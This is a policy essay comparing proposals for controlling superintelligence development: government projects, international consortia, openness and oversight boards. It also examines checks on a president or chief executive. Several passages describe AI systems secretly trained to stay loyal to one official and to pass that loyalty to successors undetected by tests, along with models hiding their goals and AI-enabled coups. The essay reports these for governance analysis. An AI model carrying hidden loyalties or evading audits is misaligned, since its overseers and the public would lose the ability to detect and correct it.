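Saunders and Aschenbrenner thus started from nearly the same facts about security, and Aschenbrenner thought those facts alone justified a government project. Saunders didn't ask for one, and none of his proposals dealt directly with theft. His remedies, like a government veto, would do little once a chief executive had superintelligence and meant to use it against the state.

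### Brundage's "CERN for AI"

Brundage had worked on policy at OpenAI. Around the end of 2024, he proposed in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that companies and countries pool their resources in one civilian project to develop the most advanced AI. He named it after CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that a group of states built and runs together. He argued that superhuman AI would put everyone at risk, so everyone deserved a share of the benefits and the project should answer to all of humanity. For that reason he didn't want the most dangerous AI in the hands of a company seeking profit or "a government pursuing its own national interests".

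He also had practical reasons. The best specialists in safety and security were scattered among rival organizations, and a project far ahead of all others could slow down without losing its lead when a safety problem appeared.

Much of this resembles The Project. Brundage wanted the United States to lead from the beginning, and suggested that the National Security Agency might test the project's defences. Like The Project, his plan put security first. Members would protect model weights to the highest level on a scale devised by RAND, a research organization with close ties to the American military, before pooling their work on making AI more capable. They would then agree on how to keep the systems safe, build AI well beyond human ability together, and distribute weaker versions around the world. He thought companies might join to escape nationalization, which he considered a possible default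 if the industry came to look reckless.

But Brundage's project would be civilian and serve global ends, unlike the military, national effort that the name "Manhattan Project" suggests. He wanted American allies and the countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment to join early, hoped every country would join eventually, and thought the question of China had to be addressed before long. He also warned against confusing secret weights with a secret organization. He thought outsiders should be able to find out who could change the AI's goals, and staff should be able to expose false claims by the leadership.

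Brundage proposed to keep the technology in one place while spreading power over it among many people. He compared this to electricity, where governments let one utility serve a region but require it to provide wide access. Governments and the public would help set the rules for the AI's behaviour, and the most serious decisions would need approval from a wide range of parties. Randomly chosen people might make some decisions, since they would have no company or rival project to protect. Brundage answered the question of who commands more fully than Aschenbrenner did, but he left a large gap because he didn't settle which decisions would need unanimity. He also said military uses were among the things he was least sure about. A body of rival states might deadlock in an emergency, when a president could decide.

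He accepted that the plan resembled the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, and that it might fail as that plan had. He was hopeful because AI began in companies rather than armies, and because its supply chain depends on a few firms such as ASML, the only maker of a machine essential for advanced chips. The project could also start small. One company might commit 1 per cent of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then go to 3 per cent, so that nobody took a large risk at once.

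### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

Kokotajlo objected to a different part of the forecast, the project's secrecy. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he warned against a laboratory and the White House working together in secret. He had kept the essay in draft for a year, so he began it at about the time OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner. The AI Futures Project, the research group he runs, published it on its blog.

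Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after they first had it. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to stay silent longer while they used the system to automate their own research. They would tell the president, because a president who learned of it from a leak might shut the project down, while one who already knew would treat the leaker as a traitor. A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would choose which warnings to take seriously. He thought the most likely result was a misaligned system that this group believed was aligned. If the system really was aligned, the group could use it to take over the government.

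He thus accepted Aschenbrenner's fear of a coup but extended it to the president and the company acting together. He also doubted that secrecy would work. The Manhattan Project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union, and he expected China to learn about an AGI project whatever Americans were told. Publishing test results and safety arguments would therefore give little away. This argument is weaker for weights and algorithms, which a rival could use immediately, and in 2025 he still wanted the weights kept from terrorists.

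Kokotajlo asked companies to publish their internal test scores once their models reached a certain level. He also wanted them to give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally, and to publish a "safety case", a reasoned argument that a system is not a danger. He conceded that the same small group would still make the decisions. He had once opposed openness because he thought it would speed up the race and that good people should get to AGI first. He changed his mind when he concluded that the race was happening anyway and that even good people would be tempted to abuse the power of AGI.

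By 2026 Kokotajlo wanted much more. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group wants an agreement among all the major powers. In an August interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo said new chips would go to secure data centres, where inspectors from several countries would make sure all research and training was published. Companies elsewhere could copy the methods and catch up, which he considered an advantage. He said a chief executive with an army of obedient superintelligences might be able to "puppet" the American government. He also said that if every leading company was in one country, its government could nationalize them and "now one man controls all the AIs". Like Aschenbrenner, he fears a single commander, and he wants more companies in more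 countries to have frontier AI.

The plan also creates a danger. Countries would build far more computing power during the years of delay, and if the agreement collapsed, they would start racing again with all of it. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, calls this computing power "dry tinder". Kokotajlo guessed that a hundred times as much computing power would make AI research about ten times as fast. To guard against this, he would make sure that each side could destroy the data centres built under the deal. The plan therefore depends on inspectors, the threat of force, and an agreement between two governments that don't trust each other. Kokotajlo later regretted that his scenario included so little American regulation before the deal, because he thought rules at home would make a deal with China easier to reach.

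### Amodei and the "entente"

Amodei had also left OpenAI, but to found a competitor, so he writes as one of the chief executives whom Aschenbrenner didn't want in sole command. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* mainly describes how much good powerful AI could do. He called his geopolitical strategy the "entente". The physicist Max Tegmark thought the strategy was fundamentally flawed and against American security interests, and wrote that others privately called it "hegemony" or "crush China".

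The entente is a proposed alliance of the United States and friendly democracies that would stay ahead in AI. Aschenbrenner wanted such an alliance too, and Altman also appealed to democracy that year. But the proposal doesn't specify who within those countries should control superintelligence. Allied governments could buy their AI from private companies, and Anthropic would then still control its own models.

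Amodei has since asked for more government power over companies like his. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in January 2026 he wrote that it was "deeply unclear" whether society had the maturity to wield the power it was about to receive. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the giant talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He wanted the government to have the legal power to block or deter dangerous AI deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance, but that accusation does not show that the rule is bad. A more serious problem is that a veto over deployment alone would not cover systems that a company kept for internal research, which were the ones that worried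 Kokotajlo.

In the August interview, Kokotajlo said that 1,000 current lab employees had signed a petition for the government to be able to slow AI development and coordinate the slowdown with other countries. He said OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it.

All these authors came to believe that the labs' own governance was not enough, but only Aschenbrenner concluded that the US government should take charge of building superintelligence.

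| Author | Whom they distrusted | Remedy | Who would have the final say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Chief executives with sole command; laboratories with weak security | A government-led project with private contractors or partners | The US government |
| Hilton and colleagues, 2024 | Companies with financial reasons to avoid oversight | Protection for employees who warn about risks | The companies, until governments oversee them |
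| Saunders, 2024 | Companies deciding by themselves | Whistleblower law, outside testing, an independent oversight body | The companies, within rules set by law |
| Brundage, about the end of 2024 | Companies seeking profit; governments serving only national interests | One civilian project shared by many countries | Member governments and companies, with a role for the public |
| Kokotajlo, 2025 | Company leaders and the White House acting in secret | Published test results and safety cases, access for outside researchers | The same leaders, under public scrutiny |
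| Kokotajlo, 2026 | Any single company or government with a monopoly | A US–China agreement to slow down and publish research | Many companies in several countries, under inspection |
| Amodei, 2026 | Political institutions too slow for AI | Legal power to block dangerous deployments | The companies, subject to a government veto |

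## Would a government project be better checked than a company?

If superintelligence would let a chief executive seize power, it would let a president do so too. Patel raised this objection almost as soon as he and Aschenbrenner began to discuss coups. He thought Donald Trump would most likely be president in 2025, and wondered why anyone who distrusted Altman or Amodei with such systems would want Trump to have them.

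Aschenbrenner expected this question and wrote in *The Project* that the country would need the government "regardless of the Administration". His argument relied on offices and laws that have outlasted many presidents, so it could not depend on who won an election, only on whether those offices and laws could still restrain a president who had superintelligence.

### Patel's comparison

Patel compared private companies with a government project under fast and slow progress. In the fast case, one developer reaches superintelligence about a year before its rivals.

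| | Private companies in control | The state in control |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast progress, with a one-year lead** | Worrying, because Altman or Amodei could use the lead to seize power | Very worrying, because the president could do the same |
| **Slower progress** | The option Patel preferred | Worse, by implication; he did not discuss it separately |

He concluded that a government project was not obviously better anywhere in this table. But he found both options alarming if progress was fast, so his conclusion does not favor the companies. A few minutes later he conceded that Aschenbrenner might have a point if going from AGI to superintelligence took only a year.

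Patel's other reason for caution was that he thought nationalization was "a one-way function", so a country should be sure of its reasons before taking a company over. This is too strong as a general claim, since the US government took over the railways in December 1917 and returned them to their owners in March 1920. AI laboratories on the verge of superintelligence would be harder to get back, because officials would gain the means to ignore anyone who asked. But a chief executive who had seized power wouldn't give it up either. Waiting keeps both options open only while nobody is close to superintelligence. Mowshowitz thought that if events were going to move as fast as Aschenbrenner expected, there would be no later chance to learn more, so the government immediately needed to be able to see what the laboratories were doing and to intervene.

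### What each safeguard could stop

When Patel pressed him, Aschenbrenner listed the checks he expected to restrain a government project but said little about how any of them would work.

Congress would have to approve trillions of dollars for the project, and could refuse or attach conditions. This power would be greatest before the computing clusters were built. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent, because almost no members of Congress knew what they were funding. Aschenbrenner wrote that the country should not repeat this. A president might also find ways to do without Congress. Aschenbrenner told Patel that private companies could perhaps finance a trillion-dollar cluster, though with difficulty. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that the Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies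 and compel companies to accept defence contracts. The president might use it to claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a leading model, although it is disputable whether this would work without Congress or the courts. A project that earned money by selling AI services would no longer need appropriations.

In a footnote to *The Project*, Aschenbrenner suggested that the Senate should confirm the key officials. Senators could reject an incompetent nominee or a president's crony. But they would vote before the nominee had any superintelligence to misuse, and they would have no say in the president's later orders.

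Aschenbrenner also relied on the courts and expected the First Amendment, which protects free speech, to stay important. A judge could order the project to stop spying on citizens. But somebody would first have to bring a case, probably about secret programmes, and officials would have to carry out the judgment. The imperial court of the Landfrieden had the same weakness. Courts are also slow. A lawsuit could take a year, and Aschenbrenner expected a decade's worth of progress in algorithms in that time.

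Allied governments might restrain the project as well. Aschenbrenner's model was the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt promised not to use atomic weapons against each other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. Allies with such a veto might prevent an attack on a third country. They would have much less influence over what a president did at home, unless they could withhold something the project needed, such as chips. Britain gave up its veto in 1948, two years after American law ended most nuclear cooperation between the two countries.

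The last safeguard was to program the AI systems to follow the Constitution. Aschenbrenner told Patel that the military works because generals may not follow unlawful orders, and that AIs could be subject to the same rule. This matters more than the other checks because it would operate as soon as somebody gave an unlawful order, without waiting for a vote or a lawsuit. Mowshowitz rejected the idea outright, saying it would fail even if developers solved the technical problem, but he did not explain why.

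Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives some reasons. In one of its scenarios, an army buys robots in a hurry during a crisis with a rival power. Developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first. Requiring the robots to obey the president sounds reasonable because the president is lawfully commander-in-chief. In a constitutional crisis, however, the authorities may disagree about what the law is, and an AI system may not know enough to judge whether an order is illegal.

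Human officers face the same difficulties, but they don't all reach the same answer. A president who wants them to carry out an unlawful order has to dismiss those who refuse and find enough who agree, which is slow and conspicuous. Copies of one model would probably all respond the same way, and whoever controlled its training could change that response in every copy. An AI that refused unlawful orders would therefore check the president only if the president could not retrain it or switch to a more obedient model.

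### Who would have the keys?

Mowshowitz asked whether members of Congress and judges would "have the keys to the ASI" (artificial superintelligence) and, if not, how they were supposed to check anything. He thought people might well remain involved in the decisions, but doubted that Congress would. He had already dismissed the long record of American institutions because it came from different conditions.

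In his view, superintelligent systems would be the weapons that matter, so a government without them would no longer be the government. The same reasoning applies to a small group of officials who kept superintelligence from the rest of the state. They would still hold office, but Congress and the courts would be unable to enforce decisions against them.

Mowshowitz thought the government had to step in at least far enough to stop a laboratory from taking over, and he did not conclude that the companies should keep superintelligence. He complained that people in these debates notice a fatal problem with one option and jump to another, which often has the same problem. Aschenbrenner and Patel both did this to some extent. Aschenbrenner moved towards the state because he feared chief executives, and Patel's fear of the state made him more comfortable with them.

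Somebody will hold the model weights, the passwords and the switch at the data centre. The Constitution divides authority among Congress, the president and the courts, but it doesn't specify who should hold these things. If the president's staff hold all of them, any check by Congress depends on whether the staff cooperate.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to run a national programme, also warned that traditional checks and balances were not designed for such a concentration of power. It called for mechanisms like the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group could use the technology unchecked. But the nuclear chain of command does not prevent this, because in the United States the president alone may order the use of nuclear weapons, and neither Congress nor the military has a formal veto. The codes and the two-person rule are meant to stop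 subordinates from launching without an order. A similar arrangement for superintelligence would keep it from chief executives and rogue employees but give one person control of it. The only check on that person would be that other people must carry out the order and may refuse if it is unlawful.

### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

Automation could make these people unnecessary. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that even a dictator needs supporters to administer the state and put down uprisings. If obedient AI systems could do this work, the dictator would no longer need human supporters, and an army and police force of drones and robots could crush any revolt.

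*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how this dependence restrains governments today. Soldiers and police could overthrow a government, or stand aside while others did, if it treated them too badly or did too much harm to the part of the population they come from. Citizens can also protest or, as a last resort, revolt. With enough surveillance and autonomous weapons, a state might foresee unrest and stop it before it put any pressure on officials.

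Patel made a rougher version of this point when he said that Americans with rifles made a takeover harder. Aschenbrenner answered that the government could crush them. Patel disagreed, citing the difficulty of the wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan, but conceded that the government could drop nuclear weapons on the whole country. Aschenbrenner was right about firepower, but an army needs many soldiers on the ground to control a hostile population, and robots could replace them.

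Patel also worried about the economics. Governments now need their citizens' capital and work, which gives citizens some bargaining power. He asked why a project with its own robot factories and technology decades ahead would trade with anybody. Aschenbrenner called this a separate question about how to distribute wealth and said he didn't know the answer.

Aschenbrenner's worry about automated companies also applies to the state, and this is the most serious difficulty for his case. If a chief executive with automated staff could stage a coup alone, a president with automated forces would not need the generals' help either. Yet when Aschenbrenner praised American institutions, generals who refuse illegal orders were one of his main examples.

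Aschenbrenner could reply that AI could replace laboratory staff, who work on computers, before it replaces soldiers, which takes robots. For some years a president would still need human soldiers and police, so a state project might be better checked than a company during that time. But Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to make the existing American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and he told Patel that only the government would build robot armies, so the project would be removing the check on itself. A usurper would not need to automate the whole army, either. Forethought's report notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

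*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues instead that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because machines cannot feel loyalty or honour, have no reason to make sacrifices for a regime, and could be hacked and turned against their owner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also warns that insiders or cyberattacks could take control of automated forces. Dictators have good reason to worry about this, but it does not help citizens much, since whoever hacked the robots would become the next dictator. A democracy's automated army could be captured in the same way.

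### One project or several?

If several organizations have comparable systems, a president who captured one of them would still face the others. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), presented as a rough research note, examined whether Western countries should combine their efforts. Hadshar and Davidson, who wrote it, concluded that nobody can be confident either way, but their best guess was that centralizing would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

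They were unsure about the other consequences. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money for defending them, but it would also attract more determined spies. It would end the race between Western companies, although teams within the project might still compete. It might give the United States a longer lead over China, and so more time to pause when safety required it, or it might provoke China into speeding up.

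They were more confident that a single project would concentrate power. With no Western rivals, fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. The project would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also be closer to the White House, because all of the president's limited time for AI projects would go to one project.

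Governments could write rules to limit these effects. Hadshar and Davidson thought such rules would be less reliable than competition, because the rules would be a matter of policy, while competing companies must offer their products widely to survive. Officials could repeal rules they found inconvenient. Hadshar and Davidson had not seen a convincing plan to stop a project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power.

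Hadshar and Davidson's argument works better against merging the laboratories than as a defence of the current arrangement. Having several companies protects the public from a president only if they don't all depend on him. A government could direct three contractors almost as easily as one, and according to a later Forethought report, executives or officials could still seize power when several companies have similar systems. Hadshar and Davidson also assumed that regulation could prevent competing companies from neglecting safety, and put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent. Someone who thinks that risk is much higher could accept their analysis of power and still want a single project.

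They did not accept that a merger was bound to happen anyway. Rising costs might reduce the number of projects, but two could survive if AI earned more than twice what it cost to develop. Antitrust law discourages monopolies, and the government could protect national security through contracts with several companies.

To keep one project from getting too far ahead, they suggested that it might have to sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. A tenfold gap is about a year's lead at the 2024 pace of progress, and about ten weeks at the pace Aschenbrenner expected during an intelligence explosion. If the leader obeyed the rule, it would shorten the lead just when a long one would be most dangerous.

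Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examined whether governments should develop AGI together, which would give allies a share of control from the start. Forethought said it did not currently plan to continue most of this work.

### Designs for a centralized project

Hadshar and Davidson suggested that if a government did create a single project, it could limit the project to safety testing and pre-training, the costly first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. The project would have to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. The government could also forbid the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. This design would spread the benefits and stop the project from buying influence. But the project would still be tempted to finish and use the most powerful model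 itself, because it would have that model before anyone else and finishing a model costs much less than pre-training it.

*AI-Enabled Coups* illustrates the danger with a story about Project Prometheus, a fictional American project set in 2030. Its head, Nathan Reeves, gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, so he orders the systems to make their successors secretly loyal to him, and each generation passes the loyalty on. Tests cannot detect this loyalty because no other organization has AI as capable as his. The armed forces buy the systems, and when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, robots surround the White House. Reeves is the kind of official whom the Senate would have confirmed under Aschenbrenner's proposal, rather than a chief executive or a president.

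The story is invented, and it assumes AI far beyond current systems. Forethought's report says researchers have already trained models to hide their true goals until they can act on them, although such deception is still basic and easy to detect. To prevent a real Reeves, developers would have to train systems to refuse to help with coups or with planting secret loyalties, and let independent groups audit the models, their training data and their training code. The armed forces would buy AI from several suppliers, and no one person would command enough military AI to stage a coup. Governments would avoid centralizing development unless they had to in order to reduce other risks.

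The three authors concede that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections. They answer that removing some would require other people's agreement, and that a leader may think about seizing power only when the opportunity is obvious. This seems reasonable, since people who would never plan a coup might still seize power if it were easy. The fear of coups could also be misused. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *AI-enabled coups* imagined leaders responding to the risk by putting their own allies in charge of the laboratories, but offered this only as food for thought.

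Hastings-Woodhouse worked out a government project's internal checks in more detail. She took no position on whether the government should centralize development, but asked how to make a centralized project safer. She mainly proposed that Congress empower a civilian-led board of technical experts to approve or forbid training larger models and using them inside the project.

She based her proposed board partly on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons sites. The president appoints up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Unlike that board, which can only make recommendations, hers could block work. Before each major stage, such as the start of training or the first use of a model inside the project, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, and they could proceed only if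 a supermajority of the board approved. The board would also vote before a model got access to more data, computers or other systems.

Any member of the technical staff who saw signs of danger could stop a training run at once, but longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. The president could also order an immediate halt. Because the data centre would be cut off from outside networks, a designated person on the site would have to carry out the order. Employees who disagreed with a decision could take their case to a panel anonymously, through a representative. Hastings-Woodhouse borrowed this idea from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which supervises nuclear power plants.

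These checks would catch a system that was unsafe or out of control, but they would do much less to stop a president from misusing one that worked perfectly. A system that always obeyed its commander could pass all the board's tests. Hastings-Woodhouse limited the board as far as possible to technical safety and kept it out of strategic decisions, partly so that it wouldn't become too powerful. She left the concentration of power outside the scope of her paper, although she listed an internal power grab among the emergencies to plan for.

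The president might also dismiss the board's members. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Hastings-Woodhouse considered the closest model for her board's powers. A serious design would need to protect members from dismissal and give them a way to stop the system without the president's cooperation. The board vote she proposes on giving a model access to more systems comes closest to this. If weapons and domestic surveillance required such a vote, and the technical locks really depended on it, the board would have one of the keys that Mowshowitz was asking about.

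### Does the objection defeat the legitimacy argument?

Aschenbrenner's comparison of track records fails because American institutions relied on people who could refuse orders. The more AI replaces those people, the weaker the American record is as evidence that a government project would be checked. He gives no separate reason to think that a president with automated forces would be easier to stop than a chief executive with automated staff.

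The principle that only a constitutional government may command military power still holds. A president is elected for a limited term and bound by law, and one who used superintelligence to stay in power would be breaking the rules that gave him authority. A company's chief executive would have no right to command an army, even if he behaved well. This is a reason to give public officials the final say over military uses, but not to put the only superintelligence in one project under the White House. A president who did that would weaken the constitutional limits that make his command legitimate.

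The case for The Project depends on its design. At a minimum, no single person should be able to command or retrain the systems alone, people outside the executive branch should be able to inspect them and shut them down, and some other organization should have AI good enough to detect hidden loyalties in those systems. A government project with these protections would probably be safer than a company under one person's control, but Patel was right that the state has no obvious advantage without them. Aschenbrenner expected the government to step in late, during an emergency. Forethought's report warns that leaders face the least scrutiny at such times, and it recommends putting the protections in place before AI can help much in a coup.

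## Was the essay predicting a government project or arguing for one?

In the fourth chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wrote that his main claim was "not normative, but descriptive", meaning that it concerned what will happen, not what should. If he was only predicting The Project, he doesn't have to defend it against the fear that a president would abuse it. But in the paragraph just before that sentence, he wrote six times, in slightly different words, that the country will need the government. The chapter's longest section is titled "Why The Project is the only way".

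He made three claims about The Project, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Where Aschenbrenner made it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| It will happen | If a lab built superintelligence tomorrow, "of course the Feds would step in" | Officials understand what the labs are building and still leave it to them |
| It should happen, and soon | "Earlier seems better"; in the interview, "ideally, you nationalize early enough" | Good reasons to wait, such as signs that AI progress is slowing |
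| It is the least bad choice | "There are no good options here"; The Project is "the only sane one" | A better option that he left out or dismissed too quickly |

Some sentences in the essay can be read as either prediction or argument. Aschenbrenner called it "an insane proposition" that the government will let a start-up develop superintelligence, which could mean that this is very unlikely or that it would be very unwise. He also called The Project "the necessary, indeed the only plausible, response" in a passage about the mood in Washington in 2026 or 2027. A reader can't tell whether he was predicting what frightened officials will think or stating his own view.

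Aschenbrenner could consider a government project the only sane choice without knowing whether it would go well. The chapter leaves that outcome open. A heading near the end reads "The Project is inevitable; whether it's good is not", and the text below it is about whether the government will be competent, how early it will act and which allies will join. He was less sure in his interview with Patel, where he said he had "very mixed feelings" about whether a government project was good at all.

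### What "inevitable" adds to the argument

Aschenbrenner argued that because "the government project is inevitable", "earlier seems better". He did not use inevitability to justify The Project in general. His arguments about espionage, safety and the chain of command would be just as strong or weak if a government project were unlikely.

The step from predicting a government project to pushing for an early one is sound if the project is certain, since the only choice left is between an early project and a late one. It can fail if the project is merely likely, because pushing may create a project that would never have existed. Suppose a reader scores an early government project at 30, a late one at 20 and regulated private companies at 80. If a late project is otherwise certain, the reader should push for an early one. If the chance of a late project is only 70 per cent, not pushing has an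 expected score of 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 80 = 38, which is higher than 30, so the reader should not push.

Aschenbrenner would have rated private control of superintelligence very low, so his case for a government project didn't depend on its being inevitable. Readers who would prefer no such project are asked to give up that preference on the grounds that it is unachievable, so the project's likelihood matters to them. In the interview, Aschenbrenner called it "reasonably likely".

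Aschenbrenner's evidence was mostly about how people react to the idea. He wrote that it surprised his friends in San Francisco but that most of them found it obvious once they had considered it. In Washington a few months before the interview, people working on AI policy told Patel that nationalization was very hard and that the law limited what the government could take over. When he asked whether this would still be so for superintelligence, they guessed that it would be nationalized. Aschenbrenner said this summarized his view. These conversations came before he published the essay, so it can't have caused the answers, but Patel's question assumed that superintelligence exists and that officials recognize it.

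### Securitization theory and Nathan Sears

The most developed objection to his claim that he was only describing comes from securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in a 1998 book. The theory explains how an issue comes to be treated as a security matter. Someone with authority declares that a threat endangers the survival of a "referent object", the thing that needs protecting, usually a state, and proposes a way out that breaks the normal rules of politics. If the relevant audience accepts the declaration, it will tolerate measures it would otherwise have rejected, such as the Covid lockdowns.

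The number of deaths alone does not decide which issues people treat this way. If air pollution from a coal plant near a border killed ten people a year in the neighbouring country, almost nobody would expect that country to bomb the plant. But if a missile from the same place killed five, the country would seriously consider bombing the launch site.

Buzan and Wæver used "macrosecuritization" for cases in which the thing said to be under threat is larger than a state, such as the West or humanity. Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, asked why macrosecuritization so often fails when the threat is to everyone. He defended his dissertation at the University of Toronto in October 2022, according to Lecavalier (2023), and the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reproduces its abstract. His three main cases were the attempt between 1942 and 1946 to put atomic energy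 under international control, the Biological Weapons Convention, and artificial intelligence since 2014.

Sears found that great powers act together when they see a danger to humanity as the main threat, and fail to when each fears its rivals more. He called these competing accounts of the threat "humanity securitization" and "national securitization". In his theory, which one prevails depends on how stable the distribution of power between states is, how much influence the domestic groups promoting each account have, and what political leaders believe about the threat.

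Three cases, one of them unfinished, are few for such a general theory. The effect of a national framing is also hard to separate from the effect of the rivalry that makes the framing attractive. An essay could influence leaders' beliefs and strengthen one domestic group, but it could do little to change the distribution of power.

Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, described the two framings as often intertwined, since a state can't survive the collapse of civilization. An appeal to humanity can also serve to expand power. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, credited Sears with one of the first systematic attempts to connect security with existential risk, but asked in their subtitle whether the result would be "safeguarding humanity or globalising power".

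### The critique in "Against Aschenbrenner"

In July 2024 a forum user called GideonF applied Sears's theory to Aschenbrenner's essays in a post titled *Against Aschenbrenner*. He argued that Aschenbrenner's account was "performative" and not descriptive, because presenting superintelligence as a matter of American survival makes the dangerous world Aschenbrenner described more likely.

GideonF's main evidence was what the essays treat as threatened and what they treat as the threat. Aschenbrenner called his position "AGI realism" and gave it three tenets: the nation's security depends on superintelligence, the United States has to stay ahead, and "we must not screw it up". GideonF thought only the last concerned protecting humanity. He also pointed out that the scenario that worried Aschenbrenner most was China or another adversary stealing an automated AI researcher just before the intelligence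 explosion, which made the adversary the threat rather than the explosion.

GideonF expected that treating AI supremacy as a matter of national survival would close off other options. He thought leaders who believed this would race even without a real competitor. The United States continued the Manhattan Project after the German bomb effort had failed, and during the Cold War it worried about a "missile gap" that did not exist. Aschenbrenner wanted a long lead so that the country could slow down for safety, but GideonF doubted that a government that had built its lead out of fear would use it that way. He also expected secrecy to push safety-minded scientists aside, as it had after World War II, and thought ordinary politics could improve cybersecurity without The Project.

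GideonF accused Aschenbrenner of arguing in a circle by using national security to show that the country couldn't pause AI development, then using the claim that pausing was "clearly not the way" to support his view of national security. GideonF thought a pause might be easier than Aschenbrenner supposed, because AGI would be so expensive that it would come much later without an emergency government effort. That argument depends on private investors being unwilling to pay, and they have since proved more willing than he implied. The Stargate data-centre plan alone was announced at $500 billion.

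He also thought Aschenbrenner had underestimated the danger of war. If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, a rival that expected it would have a reason to attack first. Both sides would know this, so they would also have a reason to agree not to build it. Whether such an agreement could hold is a separate dispute about China.

### The word count

GideonF counted 31 uses of "national security" in Aschenbrenner's text and 6 of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", three referred to a race with China and only one clearly referred to the danger AGI poses to humanity.

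These figures are reasonable evidence of emphasis, and they fit the tenets of AGI realism, but they are poor evidence of whether Aschenbrenner was predicting a government project or recommending one. In the chapter on The Project, "national security" appears about fifteen times, but six of those are in names for officials or for the "national security state". Anyone who predicted a government project, even with horror, would have to mention them. The count also misses synonyms for "humanity". The chapter uses that word once, but it also describes one of the most volatile situations "mankind has ever faced".

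A fuller method is to look at what each statement presents as the danger and what response it supports. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* applied this method to 25 statements about AI from government agencies, scientific organizations and the media. Some named adversaries and justified extraordinary measures, while others described risks that ordinary regulation could handle. Aschenbrenner used both kinds of language, but he thought ordinary regulation would be enough only if AI developed slowly. By this method too, he belongs mainly with those who named adversaries.

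### Clare's reply

In the discussion under the critique, Stephen Clare objected that GideonF had treated the matter as a choice between stories and ignored incentives. Aschenbrenner had rejected a safety treaty because he thought that if both governments understood what superintelligence could do, each would be tempted to break the treaty and race ahead, and would fear that the other was about to. Clare also thought Aschenbrenner saw national security as a means to an end. Aschenbrenner wrote that he wanted democracies to win because he did not know what the right values were and hoped many could flourish. These are claims about how the world works, so a critic has to show they are false.

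GideonF admitted that he had missed the passage on treaties, but said it relied on one view of how states behave. A state that mainly wants to be safe, he argued, might keep an agreement. He also said it made little difference whether Aschenbrenner cared about America or humanity if the resulting policy was the same. He conceded that his argument would not persuade someone who believed that cooperation was very difficult, that alignment was fairly easy and that an American lead mattered most.

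Clare then agreed that Aschenbrenner was far too dismissive of international cooperation, but said GideonF still had to show that national securitization was more dangerous overall than an attempt at cooperation that might collapse. The exchange matters much more for the claim that The Project is the least bad choice than for the prediction, because a government might start The Project even if a treaty would be wiser. Seth Herd, another commenter, thought Aschenbrenner was wrong to present his conclusion as obvious but more likely than not right about the best course.

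### A self-fulfilling prophecy?

The commenter jacobjacob agreed with many of Aschenbrenner's factual claims and timelines but had what he called an allergic reaction to the writing. He objected to the word "inevitable", to the flattering picture of a tiny group who understood what was coming, and to the chapter's closing line, "See you in the desert, friends." The series seemed to him "deliberately written to meme a narrative into existence", partly because of this language and partly because of a burst of launch-day praise that he believed was coordinated. Joseph Miller replied that nearly everything jacobjacob objected to in the writing was an empirical claim, and that anyone who thought the claims were wrong should explain why.

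Miller was right that tone does not make a claim false, but a forecast can become true because people act on it. Another commenter compared Aschenbrenner to someone selling a map that marks a town where there is none. If buyers and sellers all travel there expecting a town, there will be one. *Questionable Narratives of "Situational Awareness"* called the essays nationalistic and propaganda-like but did not allege bad intent, and a forecast can help bring about what it predicts whatever its author intended.

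There is some evidence that the essays changed minds. One person in the discussion said that reading them had moved him strongly towards national security as the most promising path, and that the critique had left him chastened. Officials and laboratory staff matter more than forum users, though. Aschenbrenner told Patel that nobody had yet explained to AI researchers that their work was vital to the country's security, and he expected many to be persuaded once somebody did.

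The history he relied on gives less support to the idea that an essay can start a project. Szilard and Einstein were advocates as well as forecasters, but the committee formed after their warning ignored for months a 1941 British report that had concluded a bomb was inevitable. Commenting under the critique, Charlie Harrison similarly suggested that military and economic incentives might matter as much as rhetoric.

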